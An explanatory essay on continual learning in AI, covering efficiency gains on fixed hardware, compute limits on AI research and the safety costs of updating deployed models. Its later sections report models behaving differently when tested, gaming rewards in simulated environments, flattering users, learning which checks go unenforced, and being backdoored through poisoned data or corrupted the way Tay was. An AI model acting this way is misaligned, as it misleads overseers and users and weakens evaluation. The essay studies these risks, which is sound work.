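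METR's tests of judgment also leave it unclear whether missing on-the-job learning explains the models' failures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff know which tests they have already tried and what went wrong, so a file of past designs with staff comments might help a model a lot. But lacking that knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because judging a philosophical argument doesn't require it.

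The Rundown AI reports that researchers at OpenAI also complained about their agents' judgment. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, sees a similar pattern. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model "almost" AGI and says its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. People usually develop judgment through years of trying things and seeing the results, so these gaps fit the argument about learning better than misread charts do. They also fit the way developers train models, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so better training before release could close some of them.

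Missing experience explains few of the known failures on self-contained work. It probably explains more of the failures on work inside an organisation, but estimates of how much vary, from a fifth of failures at the simulated bank to most of the difference between contractors and maintainers on METR's short problems.

### What companies say about failed projects

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), from the NANDA project at MIT, is the best-known attempt to explain why generative AI projects fail inside companies. It reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and attributed this to tools that don't keep feedback, adapt to their surroundings or improve over time. The findings came from interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects.

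The 95% figure is misleading as a failure rate for pilots because it includes many organisations that never ran one. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for particular tasks, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so about a quarter of the pilots succeeded.

The explanation is weaker still. When the researchers asked people to rate the obstacles, unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first and worries about output quality second. The researchers did not compare similar projects with and without tools that learn. NANDA also develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, so it has an interest in concluding that companies need more adaptable agents.

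One of its interviews nevertheless illustrates the problem. A lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract-analysis tool preferred ChatGPT because she could steer it towards the draft she wanted. ChatGPT was little better at learning than the specialised tool, so something else made it more useful. But she would not use it for important contracts, because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. On this account, an assistant could be useful without learning, but she could not trust it with the whole job unless it learned. This is a single case from 2025, and saved notes might now meet some of her objections.

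### New models as a substitute for experience

AI has improved quickly since then, but that doesn't show that learning on the job is unnecessary. Companies replace their models every few months, and each replacement can hide the old model's failure to improve.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out about four months later. They had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Safelite's installers needed most of a year to become about 1.5 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a firm can gain as much from waiting for the next model as from a new employee's first year of learning.

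Games show a similar pattern. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Anthropic found that saved notes helped Fable 5 more than its predecessor in this card game. Most of a player's progress over those six months could have come from switching to newer models, with or without notes.

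New releases also draw somewhat on learning at work, because developers train them partly on feedback from earlier models. But they are least likely to contain lessons only one firm could teach, such as the expenses assistant's exchange-rate rule.

A firm would need to test the old and new models both with and without its accumulated lessons to separate the two kinds of progress. Suppose the old model gets 60 of 100 reports right without the lessons and 70 with them, and the new model gets 75 right without them. If the new model gets 85 right with the lessons, they are as valuable as before. If it still gets 75, it has made them unnecessary. A manager who sees only the rise from 60 to 75 can't tell which is true and may conclude that waiting for new models is enough.

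## How far software can improve on fixed hardware

New models usually combine better methods with more computation, so a higher score doesn't show how much each contributed. Two of the four propositions depend on separating these contributions. One is that more computing power alone won't make AI learn on the job, and the other is that better learning would make software much more capable on existing machines. Software has become more efficient, but much of the measured gain came from applying a few methods at larger and larger scale, and hardly any came from programs learning from their own use.

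### What "no more hardware" could mean

Hardware progress could stop in three ways. Chips could stop getting faster, the number of chips in the world could stop growing, or developers could stop increasing the computation they use to train each model.

Even if chips stopped getting faster, companies could add computing power by buying more of them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Chip speeds doubling at the traditional pace of once every two years would account for less than a third of those doublings.

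If the number of chips also stopped growing, a developer could still train a model for six months instead of three, or move chips from serving customers to training. That might increase the computation used to train one model several-fold, but only once.

A limit on the computation used for each model would be the strictest limit and would break sharply with current practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training computation for the most demanding models is growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, it would reach roughly 3,000 times today's level by 2030. Under a strict limit, models could improve only through better methods, better data or learning after release. This would be the fairest test of the claim about existing hardware.

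### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times fewer operations current methods need than an older baseline to reach the same performance.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ operations last year, and this year's methods reach the same score with a third as many. Efficiency has tripled, so a new run of 10²⁵ operations is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ of last year's. If the developer also uses five times as much physical compute, effective compute rises 15-fold. If physical compute stayed fixed and efficiency kept tripling each year, the same rise would take almost two and a half years.

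This measure covers only training. Better code for running data centres, such as the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google, lets a company do more work on the same chips without making any model more capable.

In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one, its teacher. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the researcher Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. The 3% figure can mislead because it leaves out the computation used to produce the teacher. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself give a developer a better model than the best one it already has.

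### How fast efficiency grows

In 2024, Ho and colleagues published what became the standard estimate, based on hundreds of language models: the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. They revisited the question in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale. Aaron Scher made a separate estimate that year, as did Parker Whitfill with two colleagues, Snodin and Becker. Ho's post collects the results:

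| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× (median) | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho's own best guess, including later stages of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

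The ranges are enormous because the data are poor. Researchers can measure progress directly by finding models that match an earlier one with less computation. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, or 5¹² (about 244 million) in a year. Researchers can avoid such absurd results with statistical models, but these require assumptions, such as that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make Ho's growth rates as much as nine times too high.

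Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain would mean that DeepSeek-V3 was trained about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not very different. He thinks better training data explains much of the gap.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by holding computation fixed. They chose one published model design and one public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. They scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

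However, the two savings overlap. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44. The combined gain is well below every central estimate in the table. It is also the cleanest measurement, because the researchers chose the budgets themselves and didn't have to guess what each developer had spent.

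The experiment probably understates progress across the industry because it left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Patel and Han also think the main value of new designs was to stop very large training runs from failing, a benefit that wouldn't appear in small runs. But the data gains may not last. The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the newest one uses a trained classifier to pick useful text from across the web. Most of the later collections are selections from the same stock of web pages, so there is a limit to how much more filtering can help.

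People made this progress by choosing better text, changing the design and training a new model, without needing one that was better at learning. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from each example, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. If he is right, the largest potential gain on existing hardware, learning more from each example, has yet to be made, but past efficiency gains are no evidence that anyone can achieve it.

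### Gains that appear only at large scale

A new method may save a fixed proportion of the computation, or its advantage may grow with the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, allow for both with a function f. If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs

C / f(C)

Most of the improvements they tested had a nearly constant f. They retrained small transformers without newer components, such as better ways of encoding word order, and found that each component usually saved less than half the computation.

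The gain from switching to the transformer grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations, gives a 352-fold gain. Developers also learned to divide computation better between model size and data, which gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and the remaining improvements gave a 2.6-fold gain.

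Together these make about 3,360, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues' earlier method implied for 2012 to 2023. For small training runs, the total was under 100, even with generous allowances for better data.

This matters a great deal if scale stops growing. Suppose a method's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. A developer who goes from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations sees the advantage quadruple without inventing anything. A developer who stays at 10²² keeps the existing advantage but can make further gains only through new inventions or better data.

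Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain over a decade, or about 1.35 times a year. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would gain 32-fold over the same period. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57 times a year, which includes gains from better data, is not much higher. Efficiency may therefore grow three- to tenfold a year only while the industry keeps scaling up, and much more slowly once it stops.

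The apparent rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Many recent transformers use only some of their weights for each token, which saves about half the computation compared with an ordinary transformer. That saving stays at a factor of two when the baseline is the ordinary transformer, but the same series of models seems to become 63% more efficient every year when the baseline is an LSTM at ever larger scale.

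Limits on scale might also keep researchers from recognizing the next important invention. A method that helps mainly in large runs can look unremarkable in small ones, so researchers who can't do a large run may discard it.

The weak point of this argument is the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million weights, and their LSTM trend must be extended by roughly five orders of magnitude to reach the amounts of training computation used in 2023. Their analysis also stops before the recent growth in reinforcement learning. Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which he attributes to better data. He also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. So if scale stopped growing, progress would probably slow but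 not stop.

Learning from notes may help mainly at large scale. Claude Fable 5 gained more from saved files than its predecessor did, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of the difference came from extra computation, so the result is only weak evidence against the third proposition.

### The same eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Training ends when the model's error on unseen text falls to a set level (a loss of 3.28). *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the contest to a program by Andrej Karpathy that needed the equivalent of 45 minutes to reach that loss.

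| When | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

The early gains came from many changes. Contestants adopted Muon, a different rule for turning gradients into weight changes. They stored some numbers in 8 bits to speed up the arithmetic, and had attention cover short stretches of text at first and longer ones later. Most later improvements were tiny. Dropping one feed-forward layer saved 0.5%, and installing a newer version of the programming library PyTorch saved 2.4%. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes the record of 81.2 seconds, which contestants set by adding an adjustable gate to the attention units. The gate let them cut 30 training steps, and the time fell by 0.6 seconds.

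Herman Brunborg then made the run six times faster in a single step. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes giving the network hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive tokens. A retrieved hint can supply the likely end of a common phrase, so the network doesn't have to learn it in its weights. Like a cheap model with good notes, the largest recent gain in the contest therefore relied on keeping some knowledge outside the network.

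Overall, the time has fallen by a factor of about 400 on the same chips. Even before Brunborg's record, it fell by a factor of 33 in about two years, or roughly 5.8 per year. This looks inconsistent with Patel and Han's 1.57, because the amounts of compute are similar. Eight H100s running at full speed for 45 minutes could perform only about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is close to Patel and Han's largest budget.

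The two figures measure different things. The speedrun measures time, so contestants gain by keeping the chips busier, even if the number of operations stays the same. They also tune everything to a single target on a single collection of text, whereas Patel and Han used general designs published for wider use. Software tuned for one well-defined job can evidently get far more out of a machine than general-purpose software can. But a technique that wins the speedrun may not help a large model, and the contest doesn't cover office work.

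The contest also shows that software can improve without learning from one run to the next. Each run starts from random weights, and only the people and AI agents who write the next version learn from the thousands of earlier runs.

### What a brain does with its hardware

The most ambitious claims about existing hardware rest on a comparison with the brain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation would match what a brain does. Between about 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) each second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, giving 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough.

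Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Someone who has learned a profession by the age of 30 has done so with about 10²⁴ brain operations, or 10²² to 10²⁶ across Carlsmith's range. The 10²⁷-operation training runs that Greenblatt had in mind use 1,000 times the central figure and ten times the top of the range. A single H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

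Steven Byrnes, who doubts that imitation can teach a model to keep learning, concludes from comparisons like this that current models need so much hardware because they learn badly. He thinks the outer layers of the brain run a fairly simple general learning algorithm that researchers have not yet found. An AI built on it might need no more than a good gaming graphics card to think at human speed, and far less training than today's models. The human brain supports his view, since it learns on about 20 watts.

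One objection is that a newborn brain already contains the results of a very long search. Evolution shaped its wiring, its drives and the signals that guide what it learns. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines estimated that all the nervous systems in that search performed around 10⁴¹ operations, equivalent to 10¹⁷ of the lifetimes above. Researchers don't need to repeat the search, because they can reason about designs and study brains directly. The human genome is also too small to hold a trained network, but that doesn't show that its contents are easy to find, since even a short password can be hard to guess.

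The number of operations could also fall outside Carlsmith's central range. If learning depends on detailed chemistry inside each cell, imitating it could take much more computation, though he thought it unlikely that matching the brain would require more than 10²¹ operations a second. Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Storing one byte for each of a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s. An artificial network might need far fewer connections, but nobody can say how many until someone builds one.

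The comparison makes it plausible that today's chips could support a much better learner. But it gives no basis for predicting when people will find the algorithm, or whether next year's software will be twice as good on a firm's existing machines.

### Whether research needs more computing power

AI might speed up that search. If thousands of copies of a model worked on better algorithms, software could improve quickly even if hardware stayed the same. According to Ho's post, progress accelerates if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, because each improvement then helps produce the next one faster. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold.

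Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so a lot depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists describe this with a formula, shown here with equal weights for the two inputs:

R = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where σ = 1/(1 − p)

R is research output, K is computing power for research, and L is the thinking that people and AI systems contribute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose K stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to 100:

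| σ | Rise in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| Close to 0 | None |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI companies and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, computing power and labour can easily replace each other. The other model assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Its estimate of σ is about zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. They had little data, especially on research computing and wages, and concluded that the answer depends heavily on how AI research works.

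If developers stopped increasing the computation used per model, a fixed stock of chips could keep running the same number of full-scale experiments each year. Under the pessimistic model, progress could then continue at its old pace, but a hundred times as many researchers still wouldn't speed it up.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued for the optimistic side. Tom Davidson made its case on computing power in early 2025, before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates. He argued that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that very capable AI researchers would choose better experiments. He also doubted that values of σ from ordinary industries apply when the supply of labour grows a thousandfold. For technology in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence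 Explosion* (2025) uses a formula with σ equal to 1 and a 70% weight on thinking, because labour makes up about 70% of research spending. With those numbers, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises research input about 25-fold.

Davidson's point about small experiments conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' finding. If the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only at large scale, small experiments won't reliably identify those methods, however well designed they are. His argument is stronger for training data. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many of the past improvements in training data by training models on different selections and comparing their scores.

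Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. This objection is similar to the argument about learning on the job. The paper concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but probably not stop it.

Recent economic models treat the uses of computing power separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between chips used to run experiments, to run the AI researchers and to train the final model, and a shortage of any of them can slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines only the question of when AI can replace human thinking in research, and explicitly leaves out limits on experiments and training. An optimistic result from such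 a model therefore can't settle whether fixed hardware would hold research back.

A small real example suggests that AI research uses a lot of computation. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and cut the human record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The chips would otherwise have been idle, so the agents had little reason to limit their use.

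Google DeepMind's experience supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The company's safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. Argon had scored above the company's long-term trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment, according to the news site Decrypt. A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit, calling self-improvement a major factor in the quality and pace of the four Gemini 4 releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

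The statements cover different periods and may both be accurate, since AI can save researchers time on many tasks while computation still limits the final result. Neither is supported by an experiment that holds one input fixed. After weighing the wider evidence, Ho came to think a runaway acceleration was less likely than he had previously thought, because so much past progress depended on scale. But he doesn't think limits on computation rule it out.

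### What learning would cost for one busy user

Better learning gets more out of existing hardware only if the learning uses less compute than it saves. There is no published figure for how much compute this learning would take for a leading commercial model, but a rough estimate is possible.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026), a report by the firm Artificial Analysis, found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000 output tokens per task in the firm's tests and Gemini 4 Argon averaged 62,000. At 50,000 tokens per task, an AI agent given 20 substantial tasks a day would write a million tokens a day. The tests cost $1.99 per task with Argon, at a launch discount, and $3.26 with Astra, so 20 tasks a day would cost about $40 to $65.

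Patel and Han use the standard approximation for training:

C = 6ND

A model with N weights in use needs about 2N operations to produce a token and about 6N to train on it once. Leading developers don't publish N, but if it is 100 billion, training once on the day's million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about 25 minutes. At $3 an hour, that costs $1.25, or 2% to 3% of the user's bill.

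| Way of learning from one day's work | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Read a 10,000-token file of notes at the start of each task | $2 |
| Train an adapter on the day's output once | $0.85 |
| Train all the weights on it once | $1.25 |
| Train all the weights on it 50 times | $62 |
| Make eight fresh attempts at every task for reinforcement learning | $320 to $520 |

The figure for notes uses Fable 5's launch price and assumes no caching. An adapter is somewhat cheaper to train than the full model because the program doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights. Its greater advantage is storage, since each user needs a small file instead of a private copy of the model. The figure for reinforcement learning is what a customer would pay at the tested prices, so a developer's own costs would be lower.

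These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Agents often read far more than they write, and training on all the documents and tool results they read would raise the cost. Training only on the few exchanges that contained a correction would cut the cost to almost nothing. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the dollar amounts. A single pass over the day's work is cheap, but the methods with the best results so far tend to need repetition or extra practice. CLaaS, for example, did best when it could reuse each conversation for up to 50 updates, which on these assumptions would cost about as much as the work itself.

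For one user, then, computation is no obstacle to simple updates, and even heavy training might be worth the cost if it saved an expert's time. But if ten million people with this workload each trained a model once every working day, 250 days a year, they would use 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations a year, more than a 10²⁷-operation training run. Serving those users would take about a third as many. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to decide whether training separate models for so many users was worth more than training one better model for everyone.

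## What it takes to let a deployed model change

Training once on a busy user's day of work costs roughly a dollar, and Cursor already releases new versions of Composer several times a day, so cost alone doesn't explain why companies keep weights frozen. Paying for an update and releasing it are much easier than finding out what it did to the model or keeping one customer's bad or private data from affecting everyone else.

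### How an evaluation goes out of date

The results of a safety test apply only to the weights tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines how a coding assistant that learns from its users could, within six months, stop behaving as it did in testing, without anyone attacking it. Conversations with security researchers might make it better at exploiting software flaws. It might learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously with testers than with ordinary users. The same weights hold the model's skills and its safety training, so an update can erase its caution as well as its skills.

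Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points to evidence from ordinary fine-tuning. In one study she quotes, training on harmless, widely used data weakened models' safety behaviour. In another case, training on a small collection of web text turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b back into something like a raw pretrained model. None of these models had spent months learning on the job, but both cases show how little training it can take to undo a developer's work.

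Developers could test the model again after every update, but Chan doubts that they could afford to. She imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Current evaluations are too expensive to run that often, and so is the reinforcement learning that developers use to align a model before release. A model that learns from frequent tests may also get better at passing them without becoming any safer.

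Small automatic tests often miss rare faults. If an update makes a model do something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 harmful ones.

The Oxford piece suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, and requiring a new evaluation once it passes the limit. The effect of such a limit depends heavily on how developers measure drift. Suppose they use KL divergence, which measures how much a model's answers have changed, and average it over all prompts. If an update cuts refusals from 99% to 1% on one prompt in 10,000 and changes nothing else, the divergence is about 4.5 on those prompts but only 0.00045 on average. The expenses assistant described earlier, which only stopped making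 mistakes, scored 0.36, about 800 times as much. A limit on the average could therefore block the improvement and allow the dangerous change. Separate limits for sensitive subjects would help, but only for subjects that developers had thought of.

Another suggestion is to check the inside of the network after each batch of updates. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could test whether those features still worked without trying thousands of prompts. But according to the Oxford piece, nobody has mature tools for this, because current methods map networks that aren't changing.

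### An update, step by step

A developer who accepts these risks could update the expenses assistant as follows:

1. Collect the day's reports, along with the finance manager's corrections and decisions.
2. Filter out material that is wrong, private or malicious.
3. Train a candidate while the old version keeps working.
4. Test the candidate for lost skills and changed behaviour.
5. Release it to a few users and compare it with the old version.
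6. Keep the old version so that engineers can restore it.

Collecting feedback works well where users respond quickly. Cursor used a similar process for Tab, an earlier model that suggests code as a programmer types. It needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. An office that closes its accounts once a month would wait much longer for comparable feedback.

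There is less evidence that filtering works, and it can backfire, as it did when Cursor discarded Composer's invalid tool requests. Training the candidate model is more routine, though the best methods for reducing forgetting have mostly been tested on small models.

Before releasing a candidate, Jackson and colleagues run it through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, and look for significant losses. Smaller losses can go unnoticed and add up. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the score of a model that succeeds 90% of the time will vary by about one percentage point through chance, so nobody would notice a loss of 0.1 points. But releasing a new version every five hours produces 144 versions in a month. If each lost 0.1 points, the model would end the month about 14 points worse, even though every version looked as good as the one before. Developers therefore need to compare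 candidates with a fixed older version as well as with the latest one.

Tests in simulated settings have another weakness. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that during training the model can sometimes tell it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. A model that can do this may also behave differently in a test.

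Tests can also become outdated. If the firm changes its exchange-rate rule in September, a test written in March will mark the correct new behaviour as a failure. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. The assistant should convert a hotel bill in the same way whether the guest is called Anna or Omar, whichever rule is in force. Such tests need few resources and no up-to-date answer key. Chan also suggests using classifiers to monitor a model while it is in use. Some of these use the model's internal signals and need a fraction of the computation of a second language model. She says that researchers have yet to apply these methods to continual learning, and that the methods probably won't be enough.

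Releasing a candidate to a few users gives the most realistic evidence, but detecting a small change takes a lot of use. A firm would need about 3,500 reports on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 73% at the usual 5% significance level. Cursor has enough users to collect that many, but a single firm might need years. A short trial can also miss harm that users enjoy at first, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o learned to flatter users because they approved of it.

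Going back to the old version is the most dependable step, because a saved copy of the weights doesn't change. But it also removes everything useful the model has learned since then, and it doesn't correct the expense reports that the faulty version has already filed. If those reports stay in the training data, the next candidate may learn the same fault. The Oxford piece proposes keeping detailed logs of what a model learned. With those logs, engineers could remove the bad batch and train again on the rest.

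### Hostile and misleading experience

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the classic example of users corrupting a system that learns from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users led it to post racist and abusive messages. The company had tested Tay with different groups of users beforehand, and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users told Tay to say, so the episode is better evidence of the danger of unfiltered input than of the danger of training on conversations.

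Later research shows that an attacker may need very little material. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of different sizes on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger one trained on more than 20 times as much text. For a service that trained on a million conversations a day, 250 conversations would be 0.025% of one day's data. The comparison is loose, because the experiment involved pretraining and a fairly harmless fault, but the result suggests that a huge amount of good data doesn't necessarily protect a model from a small amount of bad data.

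Gradual learning also makes an attack harder to spot. A company that offers fine-tuning can scan a customer's whole dataset before training begins. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could give a continual learner the same material in small pieces that might each look innocent. If the system stores its lessons as text, a filter can at least check what it has retained. Limiting how much any one user can influence an update would also help, though less against an attacker with many accounts.

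A deployed model can also learn bad behavior from honest users. The same essay compares a system that learns at work to people who become less truthful about their time because their employer rewards billable hours. An expenses assistant rewarded for every approved report might learn which claims the finance manager never checks.

### Privacy between customers

The expense reports may be confidential even though the exchange-rate rule isn't. For example, a series of hotel bills near a competitor's head office could reveal a planned takeover. If the provider trains a shared model on those reports, another customer might be able to extract the information. In 2020, researchers recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, including names and telephone numbers. Some of the passages had each appeared in only one training document.

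Removing names reduces the risk, but the remaining details may still identify a company. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. In its simplest form, it requires that for any possible result of training,

P(result with the customer's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The training program limits how much each customer can change the weights, then adds random noise to hide what remains.

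This protection limits how much any one firm's data can influence a shared model, so it conflicts with learning a rule that only one firm uses. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of using the firm's exchange-rate rule if it never trains on the firm's data. With ε = 0.1, training on that data can raise the chance to at most about 1.1%, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. The model can still learn habits that many customers share, but a single firm's rule has to be kept somewhere private, such as in that firm's own notes or adapter. The provider can also delete these if the customer leaves.

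### A private copy for every customer

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so a provider that gave each customer a separate copy would need 140 GB of storage per customer. A rank-16 adapter covering all the main weight matrices in a typical model of this size has only about 207 million weights, which take up 0.41 GB.

| Kept for each customer | Size | Total for 10,000 customers |
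|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model | 140 GB | 1,400 TB |
| An adapter of rank 16 | 0.41 GB | 4.1 TB, plus one shared copy of the model |
| A 10,000-token file of notes | About 40 KB | 0.4 GB, plus one shared copy of the model |

Disk space is cheap, so memory on the chips matters more. A separate copy of the model for one customer fills most of two H100s and leaves room for only about 61,000 tokens of context. At $3 an hour per chip, keeping it loaded costs about $4,300 a month. A hundred customers would need 200 chips. Four chips could instead hold one shared copy and a hundred adapters, with 139 GB left for context, though busy customers would need more. Sharing a copy also lets the server process different customers' requests together, because most of the arithmetic uses the same weights.

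Adapters don't solve the testing problem, since 10,000 adapters make 10,000 slightly different models. At about $2 per task, the rough cost of the agent tests described earlier, a 1,000-task test would cost $2,000, compared with about a dollar to train the adapter. Testing every customer's model daily would cost $20 million a day. Shorter tests would cost less but miss more faults. An adapter also fits only the model it was trained with, so providers would have to train and test it again for each new release. Notes, however, can move to the new model, as they did at the simulated bank.

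### Rules for products that keep learning

Regulators have started to write rules for products that change after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a significant change can require a new application. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

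For example, a company that sells software for reading X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release a new version only if it misses no more tumours than the current one. Retraining the software to detect a different disease would fall outside that plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application.

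These plans suit scheduled updates better than devices that change themselves while in use. In late 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to MedTech Dive.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, which include some of those used in hiring, education and medicine. Providers must assess whether such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under *Article 43* of the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

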